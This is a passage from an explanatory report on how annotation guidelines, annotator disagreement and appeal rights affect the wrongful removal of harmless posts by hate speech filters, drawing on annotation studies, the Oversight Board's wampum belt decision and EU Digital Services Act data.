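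The short definition did not help. The groups without detailed guidelines also did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about, which suggests that people with a one-sentence definition fall back on their own views. Annotators for many datasets received little more than such a definition.

Agreement would be higher on ordinary tweets, since the team chose contested ones. The experiment also tested only one set of guidelines, and the team did not train a classifier on the labels, so the results can't show whether detailed guidelines reduce false positives.

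Long guidelines also take time to learn. Before labelling *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues had their annotators practise on batches of 100 posts until agreement reached an alpha of 0.7.

### Asking about features or asking about the rule

Suppose a forum bans obscene language. A developer could ask annotators whether each comment contains obscene language and count every "yes" as a violation, or could show them the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods give different results, although logically they should give the same ones.

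The team invented four rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a policy on dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each rule banned three features, and any one of them was a violation. A comment broke the forum's rule if it was negative about a sensitive characteristic such as race or religion, was threatening, or used obscene language.

For each rule, the team collected 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one banned feature was arguably present. Twenty people judged each item in each of two conditions, giving 40,000 judgements per condition. In one condition, people were not told about any rule and only marked which of the three features they saw. The researchers counted a violation if a person marked at least one. In the other, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

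The paper calls the first set of labels "descriptive", but they answer factual questions and are not opinions in Röttger's sense. "Feature labels" and "rule labels" are clearer names.

Feature labels produced more violations under all four rules. The share of people who found a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The two conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments, the smallest effect of the four.

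Of the four, only comments resemble content moderation. Even the 3.5% figure may overstate the evidence from individual comments, because the test used a 5% significance level and could mark up to 5% of comments as different by chance alone. The average over all 2,000 comments is better evidence, because the difference there was far too large to be chance.

The team tested whether the people who saw only the features judged them differently because they did not know the purpose. They asked a third group about the same features but added some context, which for comments was whether the text was "respectful". The gap did not close, and for comments the share with a significant difference rose to about 10%.

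Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a mistake could harm somebody, while a mistake about a feature is only a factual error. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits another result, that people who had read the rule were less likely to report 11 of the 12 features.

A model trained on feature labels learns this extra strictness. Suppose 11 out of 20 people consider a mild swear word obscene, but only 8 out of 20 think a comment containing it breaks the rule. A model trained on the first set of answers will score similar comments at about 0.55, and a model trained on the second at about 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first model flags them.

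The team trained models on both kinds of label and tested them on new items, treating the rule labels as correct. Under all four rules, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and had a higher false positive rate. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

For comments, switching a small language model from feature labels to rule labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from keeping the feature labels and switching to a larger model. But these results varied a good deal between training runs, and only some statistical tests showed a significant difference.

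Models trained on rule labels have an advantage in the test because they are scored against labels of the same kind. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people would decide under the rule, as it usually is in moderation. The paper names Perspective as a system that used factual labels for this purpose. It also classes Röttger's detailed guidelines as factual, because annotators following them judge whether a post meets a definition, not whether it breaks a platform's rule. Developers can avoid the problem fairly cheaply by showing annotators the actual rule, then asking for a verdict, followed by reasons.

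### What the guidelines should settle

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, drew on law and social science to list five things that a definition of hate speech should settle:

- The groups that the rule protects.
- Whether attacks on a socially dominant group count. A rule can treat them like any other attack, ignore them, or count only severe cases such as calls for violence. This choice would settle many posts like those transgender users reported losing, which criticised men or white people.
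- Whether the speaker matters. A rule might exempt people who reclaim a slur for their own group, or give artists and politicians more freedom.
- How the post must refer to the group. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it is not hate speech unless a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic connects the threat to the group.
- The possible consequences that count. Most definitions cover incitement to violence or hatred, and some add discrimination or insults to a group.

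The team compared the definitions used in 20 English datasets. None took the speaker into account, and two, including the Hatebase collection, did not name the protected groups. Annotators who follow such a definition have no basis for treating a reclaimed slur differently from a hostile one.

Guidelines should also state how much context annotators may use, such as the post a reply answers. Annotators who don't see that post may misjudge many replies, as probably happened in the study of Bluesky's labels.

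Rules that exclude certain posts from the hate speech label protect harmless posts most directly. For their audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues based their guidelines on the company's own policy and created a separate "offensive" label for insults and profanity that do not target a protected group. The guidelines in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) exclude posts that only accuse someone of being hateful, including some counter-speech.

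Borderline examples are most useful where annotators disagree most. In HateXplain, 42.6% of all disagreement is over whether a post is hateful or merely offensive, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026). But the examples need variety. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) found that, in datasets for testing language understanding, biases in workers' contributions began with the instructions they were given.

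Better guidelines do not always lead to fewer flags. Annotators of a Turkish dataset described in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) at first labelled many offensive posts as neutral, apparently because they agreed with the posts. For a second round, the researchers wrote fuller guidelines with many edge cases, and they report that the labels improved.

Even the layout of the screen affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets from the Hatebase collection. They gave all the annotators the same definitions and examples but randomly assigned each one to one of five layouts. When annotators judged a tweet for both hate speech and offensive language on one screen, 26.8% of their labels were "hate speech". When they judged a whole batch for hate speech before going back to judge it for offensive language, the share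 was 33.5%. Classifiers trained on the five sets of labels also differed in their predictions, though less than the labels did.

### One remark under three instructions

Khurana and colleagues discuss the remark "Women really have a horrible sense of fashion with their white sneakers!" If it appeared as a tweet and annotators only had to decide whether they personally found it hateful, some would see a silly joke and others would see contempt for women. Both answers would be correct, because the question is about each annotator's own reaction.

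Under Röttger's short definition, women are a protected group, but annotators must still decide for themselves whether the tweet is "abusive".

Khurana and colleagues also wrote guidelines for a hypothetical platform that removes only hate speech that is illegal in the Netherlands. The questions apply to texts that contain some form of abuse, so we assume annotators accept that this tweet does.

| Question | Answer for the sneakers tweet |
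|---|---|
| Does it target people by race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, sexuality or disability? | Yes, by gender |
| Does it refer to the group through a stereotype, group characteristic or slur? | Yes, it names women |
| Does it incite violence, hatred or discrimination? | No |
| If it only insults a group, is the insult based on race, religion, sexuality or disability? | No, so it is not hate speech |

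The last question omits gender because Dutch law does. If the tweet were about Muslims instead of women, it would count as hate speech under the same guidelines. Khurana and colleagues call the omission debatable, but people can at least see it and argue about it. Nobody could tell from a majority vote on the first question why the tweet stayed up or came down.

This checklist has the weakness that Balagopalan and colleagues identified, because it splits a rule into factual questions. Also asking annotators for an overall verdict would show whether those who answer "yes" at each step think the post violates the rule.

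### A different definition changes the errors

A more precise definition may not protect harmless posts. In *Beyond Hate* (2026), Herrmann, Eder and colleagues relabelled 2,030 memes from a well-known collection whose only labels were "hateful" and "not hateful". They labelled incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) separately from intolerance (content that attacks groups or threatens pluralism). About 13% of the memes were uncivil but not intolerant, and a filter that can't tell rudeness from intolerance might flag these by mistake.

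The team trained two open models that read images and text, first on the original labels and then on the new ones. The table shows their errors in detecting hateful or intolerant memes. The last column gives the precision each model would have if 1% of memes broke the rule, which is an invented base rate.

| Model and label | False positive rate | Harmful memes missed | Precision at a 1% base rate |
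|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, hateful | 1% | 75% | 20% |
| LLaVA, intolerant | 9% | 52% | 5% |
| Qwen, hateful | 4% | 58% | 10% |
| Qwen, intolerant | 9% | 36% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues welcome the new balance because the models miss much less harmful content, and they do not consider the increase in false positives substantial. That is understandable for their collection, where more than a third of memes are harmful. But on a platform where harmful memes are rare, LLaVA would flag about nine times as many harmless memes as before.

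The comparison is inexact because the team scored each model against its own set of labels, and "intolerant" covers some political attacks that "hateful" does not. GPT-5.1, which they did not train on either set, had almost the same false positive rate on both (22% and 21%).

The wording of a definition also matters when a language model reads it directly instead of learning from labelled examples. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three fairly small models with definitions assembled from interchangeable parts. Without a definition, Mistral, one of the three, misclassified 34.8% of harmless posts that resemble hate speech. This fell to 23.3% when it was given a definition stating that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech. But the share of hateful posts with disguised spellings that it missed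 rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. The effects differed between models, so a developer can't assume that an exclusion that helps one model will help another.

An overall score can hide changes in individual decisions. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), adding a dataset's own definition changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of the models' decisions. One model changed its decision on 19.1% of the texts in a dataset, but its overall score moved by only 0.7 points because the corrections and the new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

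### Objections to written rules

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from Kern's experiment. When a model repeated the task under identical conditions, the median agreement between its runs was 0.91, but agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54. A model can therefore be consistent without judging as people do, though the human labels are not necessarily right either.

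A written rule at least makes it possible to check a label. *Digital Guardians* (2025) compared labels in a collection of German newspaper comments with the collection's own guidelines and found some that appeared to break them. Labels that record opinions can't be checked this way. High agreement suggests that annotators understood a rule in the same way, but only a check against the rule can show that they understood it correctly.

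A clear, consistently applied rule can also be unfair. The guidelines in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* exclude accusations of hatefulness, but they also state that slurs and highly uncivil language are "often indicative of hate". Annotators who all followed that advice strictly would agree perfectly while mislabelling friendly tweets in African American English and posts that reclaim a slur.

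The usual reply is that people can challenge and amend a written rule. Guidance can help, since annotators found fewer AAE tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues told them the likely dialect and explained some of its vocabulary. But a fair rule about slurs is hard to write because annotators often don't know who the author is and, as Chance and colleagues found, members of the same community disagree about slurs aimed at them. Writing the rule down lets people see the unfairness but does not remove it, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

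No guidelines cover every post, so annotators must still use their own judgement on some. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I'm not sexist but female comedians just are not funny!" Under their Dutch guidelines, this is hate speech if it incites discrimination and permitted if it is only an insult. They point out that the comment may be fairly harmless from someone with few followers but could damage women's careers if an influential critic made it. Annotators who can't see who wrote the comment will have to guess how harmful it is.

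Developers can add such cases to the guidelines as they find them, but this has limits. *Discipline and Label* (2024) cites an analysis in which most disagreements came from hard cases, and argues that reducing disagreement does not make subjective labels objective. Good guidelines can still confine personal judgement to the hard cases. In Röttger's experiment, they replaced it for most of the 200 tweets, even though all 200 had divided the original annotators.

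*Web(er) of Hate* (2025) argues that even when researchers discourage subjectivity in their annotators, the researchers' own frame of reference still shapes the definitions. This is true, but vague instructions leave the definitions to whichever annotators are available, and nobody can see what those annotators decided or why.

Röttger and colleagues accept that choosing one rule may mean disregarding minority views, especially if marginalised people have no part in writing it. They recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work. But annotators must follow the rule and can't change it, so their diversity helps mainly with posts the rule leaves open. People who speak the dialect or use the reclaimed word would have more influence if they helped write the exclusions and choose the borderline examples before labelling began.

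## From 2021: using annotators' disagreement instead of a majority vote

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement in Röttger's experiment. Other researchers want developers to keep the disagreement and train models on it. They argue that reasonable people can understand a post the same way and still differ on whether it is hateful, so a majority vote treats one side's judgement as fact and drops the other side's.

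### What a majority vote leaves out

A small group loses most of these votes. Suppose one annotator in ten belongs to the group that a post mentions. A random panel of three will include at least one member of the group 27% of the time, but members will be the majority only 3% of the time. If they read a word differently from everyone else, the final labels will rarely reflect this.

According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) found in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that the merged labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators. The 2024 paper adds that piecework sites often let one person label as many posts as they like, so a dataset may mostly record the opinions of its busiest annotators.

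Voting can also make labels inconsistent. Two posts may contain the same phrase but go to different panels, and only one panel may find the phrase offensive. The classifier then receives contradictory labels even if every annotator was consistent, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*.

Carelessness probably does not explain most of the disagreements. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words behind their decision, and Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights on posts that divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive". For 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They apparently saw the same evidence but disagreed about whether it made the post hateful or offensive.

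### How annotators' beliefs relate to their ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied who finds which posts offensive. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swearing but were otherwise harmless, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. One set of questions, which the team called a scale of racist beliefs, measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

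The table shows correlations between these answers and the ratings. A dash means that the team found no clear link.

| Annotator's views | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |

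Annotators' racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. The paper's summary mentions both links but not how much weaker the second is. Contrary to the team's expectation, Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

In the second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. The 270 posts in AAE could also contain swear words and slurs, which made them more like the posts that filters wrongly flag. Conservative annotators rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference in racism ratings was larger for posts that contained the N-word with a final "-a". The annotators' own race again made no difference.

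These results suggest that annotators' politics contribute to wrong labels on AAE, but they give little reason to expect that hiring Black annotators alone would correct those labels. However, the team recorded annotators' race but not whether they spoke the dialect. It also asked for opinions without defining "offensive" or "racist", and a written rule might have narrowed the differences.

### How much disagreement a good score can hide

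Developers normally test a classifier against majority labels, so dissenting annotators don't affect its score either. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how classifiers would score if each annotator's judgement counted separately. They used Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten people.

Some disagreement is error, because people misread a comment or would answer differently on another day. About 100,000 of the ratings came from people who had rated the same comment more than once, so the team could estimate how often annotators contradict themselves. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, for example, the method treats 54% of the ratings as settled judgements of "toxic", 28% as settled judgements of "not toxic" and 18% as errors. It leaves out the errors and compares the classifier with the remaining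 ratings.

The team applied this test to an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label, and to a real one with a popular design.

| | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier, majority labels | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect classifier, individual judgements | 0.73 | 77% | 49% |
| Real classifier, majority labels | 0.97 | 53% | 83% |
| Real classifier, individual judgements | 0.73 | 51% | 50% |

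A precision of 77% means that 23% of the judgements on comments flagged by the perfect classifier were "not toxic". A recall of 49% means that about half of all "toxic" judgements were outvoted by the majority. The exact figures depend on how slips are estimated, and another method gave the perfect classifier an AUC of 0.81.

The real classifier's recall fell by 33 percentage points and its precision by only one. So in this data, the people whom a majority vote overrules mostly wanted more comments flagged. Taking their views into account could increase flags and might not protect harmless speech.

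### One split post, four methods

Suppose a gay man greets his friends online with a reclaimed slur. Annotators A and B label the post hateful. Annotator C, who is gay, labels it harmless. A majority vote labels the post hateful.

Soft labels keep the proportions, so the post counts as two-thirds hateful and one-third harmless. During training, the program adjusts *p*, the probability it gives to "hateful", to make this quantity as small as possible:

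loss = −(2/3 × ln *p* + 1/3 × ln(1 − *p*))

The loss is smallest when *p* is 0.67. With the majority label, the loss is −ln *p*, which keeps shrinking until *p* reaches 1. If the classifier reaches the minimum loss on this post, soft labels prevent the post from being flagged only if the platform's threshold is above 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform flags the post with either kind of label.

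Davani and colleagues instead gave the classifier a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share the part of the model that processes the text, but each has its own final layer, trained only on that annotator's labels. From our post, A's and B's outputs would learn to predict "hateful" and C's would learn to predict "harmless". For a new post, the model predicts the label each annotator in the dataset would give and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

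The team tested this on 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network, with labels from 18 annotators. The scores below measure how well each model predicted the majority label. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3 |
| One output per annotator | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5 |

For every 100 hateful posts, the ordinary model wrongly flagged about 70 harmless ones and the new model about 42, but the new model caught nine fewer of the hateful posts. The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts, and 58% of these were harmless posts that only the ordinary model flagged. Many of those harmless posts contained slurs or the names of groups.

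This is the most direct evidence that using disagreement can reduce false positives. But a higher threshold would probably have made the ordinary model more precise too, and the team did not report that model's precision at 60% recall. Only the small gain in F1 suggests a real improvement. The method also needs many labels from each annotator, and training thousands of outputs would take a lot of computation. *Beyond Majority Voting* reduces the computation by grouping annotators who tend to agree, and reports better results than either a majority vote or a model for each annotator.

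A third method predicts how the people targeted by a post would rate it. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained one model to predict which group a text might harm and another to predict how an annotator with a given background would rate it. For our post, the first model should identify gay people as the group, and the second would predict the ratings of gay annotators such as C. If these differ from the majority's, the system can mark the label as doubtful.

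Fleisig and colleagues used comments collected by Kumar and colleagues and rated from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). Their system's predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. The system identified the targeted groups exactly in 58% of 100 test comments and at least partly in 81%. Its predictions were among the least accurate for transgender annotators, and transgender people are among the groups that report having harmless posts removed. The main results include a separate error figure for comments that the targeted group found offensive, but none for comments that only people outside the group found offensive, which matter most for over-removal.

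*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, built from the same ratings, that lets the operator choose the group. A moderator fills the twelve seats of a jury by specifying characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The program draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median result. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic.

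Suppose the model predicts a rating of 1.5 from people like A and B and 0.4 from people like C. If two of the 12 jurors are like C, the average is (10 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.4) ÷ 12, or 1.32, and the system classifies the post as toxic. If six are like C, the average is 0.95 and the system classifies the post as acceptable. The text and the predictions are the same in both cases, so the operator's choice of jury determines the outcome.

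The system predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a classifier trained on merged labels. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the annotators' group memberships had an error of 0.81, so about two-thirds of the overall improvement came from learning how particular people rate comments.

The team also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 juries it analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data implied, and on average they changed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that were more contested. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, but these results don't show that the new decisions were better. Six moderators expected their juries to find more comments toxic.

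### Disputed posts remain hard

Muhumuza and colleagues tested three of these approaches on HateXplain, where each post was labelled "hateful", "offensive" or "normal" by each of three annotators. They trained three models of the same type, one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
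|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled offensive | 45% | 46% | 25% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The last row covers only posts that divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive". On these posts, separate outputs lowered the model's confidence in its mistakes, which is useful, but did not reduce the number of mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers must fix the problem when they collect labels. They recommend replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5.

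The accuracy figures call for caution because the test appears to treat the majority label as correct. It would therefore count a prediction that matched the dissenting annotator as an error, although matching dissenters is part of the purpose of these methods. When three annotators split two to one, an annotator picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time. But the models also rarely agreed with dissenters. On disputed posts, their predictions matched a minority annotator 29% of the time with majority labels and 31% with each of the other methods.

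Separate outputs may have failed here because each annotator had labelled too few posts. Davani's 18 annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each, while the 106 in this test averaged at most about 435. Davani and colleagues saw a similar problem with posts labelled for six emotions. Their method beat the ordinary model on only two of the six, but on four when they kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels.

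Averaging all the outputs can also let the majority outweigh the minority again at the last step. Jury learning avoids this by letting the operator give some annotators more weight, but Muhumuza and colleagues could not test it because HateXplain does not record who its annotators were. Their results come from one dataset and one type of model, so they do not show whether a well-chosen jury would do better on disputed posts.

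### Recruiting annotators from the affected group

Both sides of this debate often recommend hiring annotators from the group that a post concerns. They may know uses of a word that outsiders miss, and they bear the consequences of a filter's mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on gang-related tweets in which annotators who knew how the community used language made better-informed judgements than others. They also cite Waseem's finding that less experienced annotators were more likely to label posts as hate speech.

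Members of the same group can still disagree. Chance and colleagues asked 21 people about slurs that their own communities have partly reclaimed. Each person annotated 100 posts, and agreement was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the N-word and 0.21 for the "b-word". These figures are averages over seven questions, some of them difficult, such as what kind of reclamation a post showed. But agreement was still only 0.17 to 0.20 on the more practical question of whether a moderation system should report the post if its author belonged to the group.

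The team recruited each panel's six to nine members through organisations for people working in AI and gave them no training. The annotators saw only the text. One annotator connected a post about a "lemonade moment" with Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. More context and a clear rule might therefore have raised agreement.

Some differences were more personal. A trans interviewee did not use the anti-gay slur because they saw it as a word for gay men to reclaim. Neither guidelines nor better recruitment would remove differences like this.

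Although the annotators often disagreed about individual posts, their answers as a group still showed that Perspective treated Black authors like outsiders. For posts with the N-word, Perspective's score for attacks on identity differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported if they assumed an outsider had written it, but by 0.42 if they assumed the author was Black. Perspective gave none of these posts a score below 0.40.

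This supports recruiting several people from the affected group for each post and keeping all their answers. Using one representative, or a majority vote within the group, would again hide disagreement, this time among the group's members. For AAE, recruiting people who know the dialect makes more sense than recruiting by race.

Muhumuza and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats against one's own community harms annotators psychologically. They call for proper pay, clear warnings, mental health support and a real choice about taking part. Chance and colleagues paid annotators $45 for 100 posts, gave them about two weeks and encouraged breaks. Of the 54 people who initially volunteered, 21 finished, though the study does not show how many left because of the content.

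Recruiting annotators by identity also requires them to disclose it. Detailed records could make them identifiable, which could endanger them in a country that persecutes their group. Fleisig and colleagues found that three facts about annotators (their race, the social media they use and whether they think toxic posts are a problem) predicted their ratings about as well as a full demographic profile. That reduces the need for intrusive questions, but they warn that predicting a group's opinions is no substitute for asking its members.

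### A platform must still decide

Gordon and colleagues note in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that even if a classifier predicts exactly how people would split, the platform must still make a decision, such as whether to remove the gay man's greeting. A written rule can determine this in advance, while in jury learning it depends on the choice of jurors. That choice can be as unfair as any rule, since an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist filter. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that users can challenge it.

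A platform can also use predicted disagreement to decide when not to rely on the classifier. Davani and colleagues measured it by multiplying the share of the model's outputs that labelled a post hateful by the share that labelled it harmless. The result is 0 if all the outputs agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.05 when the model was right, equivalent to a vote of about 17 to 1, and 0.20 when the model wrongly flagged a harmless post, equivalent to about 13 to 5. A platform could send posts with high disagreement to a person instead of removing them automatically.

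Human reviewers could not check every post that divides people. *HateDay*'s annotators were divided on 6.6% of random tweets, which would be about 25 million a day on Twitter in 2022. Reviewing only the divisive posts that the classifier has also flagged would make the number far smaller. But annotators often disagreed about correctly flagged posts too, with an average disagreement of 0.14, so reviewers would also receive many posts that really were hateful. The model also misclassified a small but significant number of posts with high confidence, and this method would never send those to a reviewer.

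## From 2021: the right to reasons and an appeal

If a classifier is confidently wrong about a harmless post and the platform removes it, the author may be the only person who notices. Correcting the mistake then depends on the author finding out what happened and on someone reading the post again. Since 2021, a review body funded by Meta and a European law have pushed platforms to make both easier.

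### A wampum belt on Facebook

Meta created the Oversight Board, an outside panel, to hear appeals against decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but can decline its wider recommendations. In January 2021, in one of its first decisions, the Board considered an Instagram post from Brazil about breast cancer symptoms that Meta's software had removed as nudity. The Board recommended that Meta tell users when software has made a decision and, in some cases, let them appeal to a person.

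The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, from later that year, shows that people can also misjudge a post. In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. The belt commemorated the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", quoted the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States. In the accompanying text, the artist explained the images and said the post was meant to raise awareness of a "horrific story".

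One classifier gave the post's content a low confidence score for hate speech, and another predicted that many people would see the post. Because widely shared hate speech can do more harm, Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer, who judged it to be hate speech and removed it. The post had over 4,000 views by then, and no user had reported it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer also judged it to be hate speech.

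The software flagged the counter-speech with low confidence, and the system referred the post to a human reviewer, as many researchers recommend for doubtful cases. The reviewer wrongly removed it, and the appeal did not correct the mistake. Meta restored the post only after the Board had selected the case. It notified the artist a month later, two days after the Board asked to see the notification.

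Meta could not explain why both reviewers made the same mistake, because its moderators do not record their reasons. The Board identified several possible causes. Internal guidance told moderators to lean towards removal if the author's intent was unclear, and gave them little help in recognising counter-speech. Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region and may have known little about residential schools. The second reviewer also did not know that the artist had contested an earlier decision. Meta withheld this information to avoid biasing the review, but the Board thought it might make reviewers more careful.

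The Board made three recommendations:

- Meta should notify users promptly and accurately of any action on a post they have appealed about, and acknowledge the Board's part in it.
- It should test whether reviewers are more accurate when they know that a user has contested the first decision, ideally while also letting the user supply context.
- It should measure accuracy on posts that the hate speech rule specifically allows, such as those that condemn hate or reclaim a slur, and compare reviewers inside and outside the region the post came from.

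The last recommendation was difficult to carry out because reviewers marked posts only as violating or non-violating, so Meta had no ready sample of permitted counter-speech on which to measure errors. The Board also asked how well the classifier performed and which thresholds Meta had used, but the company said it did not have time to prepare the information.

The Oversight Board objected to judging the system by its average accuracy, because good overall results can hide frequent mistakes on a small category of posts. It repeated this point in a later decision on reclaimed slurs. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, though a response does not always mean that Meta changed anything. The Board can hear only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives.

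### What European law requires

In the *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, the European Parliament and Council gave users in the EU legal rights to reasons and an appeal. The Act has applied in full since February 2024, with exemptions from some duties for small companies. Five articles matter most for over-removal:

- Article 14 requires platforms to explain in clear language what they restrict and how they moderate, including their use of algorithms and human review. They must enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression.
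- Article 15 requires a public report on moderation at least once a year. The report must describe any automated tools, with indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and the safeguards that the company applies.
- Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons. The platform must state what it did, which rule or law it relied on and why, whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision, and how the author can challenge the decision. This covers demotion as well as removal, so an author whose post a platform hides from recommendations should also find out.
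- Article 20 requires a free internal complaints system, open to users for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.
- Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Platforms must engage with it in good faith but do not have to follow its decision.

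Under these rules, Meta would have had to tell the artist that software had found the post. The rules might not have saved the post, because human reviewers had already made both decisions. Article 20 guarantees human involvement, but not that the second reviewer will understand the post better than the first.

Letting users explain their posts might help limit over-removal. In a 2021 case about a meme, the Board recommended that Meta let users indicate in an appeal that their post fell under an exception to the hate speech rule. Five years later, Meta agreed to something similar under pressure from regulators. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to give their reasons in a text box and attach up to three files.

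Meta has four months to carry out these and other commitments, which are now legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026. Meta thereby avoided a possible fine. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that they do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

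### How much platforms automate and how much they reverse

The share of removals that software makes varies greatly between rules. These figures from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) cover posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings:

| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
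| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All rules | 23,800,120 | 81% |

The overall figure of 81% is high largely because of spam. For hateful conduct, people made about half of the removals, so software acting alone can't have caused all the errors in that category. By contrast, software made all but 26 of Facebook's 48,115 decisions to demote posts in connection with hateful conduct.

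Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. The entries record whether the platform used automation but omit the post itself, so outsiders can count the decisions but not check them. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 were made to enforce their own terms and conditions, not to remove content reported as illegal.

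According to the same press release, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Act began to apply. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' reports, which show that they fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million appealed decisions, or 39%.

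This average combines very different services. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users complained about, YouTube 10% and Snapchat 12%. The online shops Amazon and SHEIN reversed 67% and 94%, but their cases probably concern product listings more than opinions. In some reversals, the platform may have taken a post down, because Article 20 also lets people complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported.

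### Why a reversal rate is not a false positive rate

Maynard describes the reversal rate as the closest thing in the DSA data to a "self-graded error rate". But a platform can have a low reversal rate and still remove many more harmless posts than its competitors.

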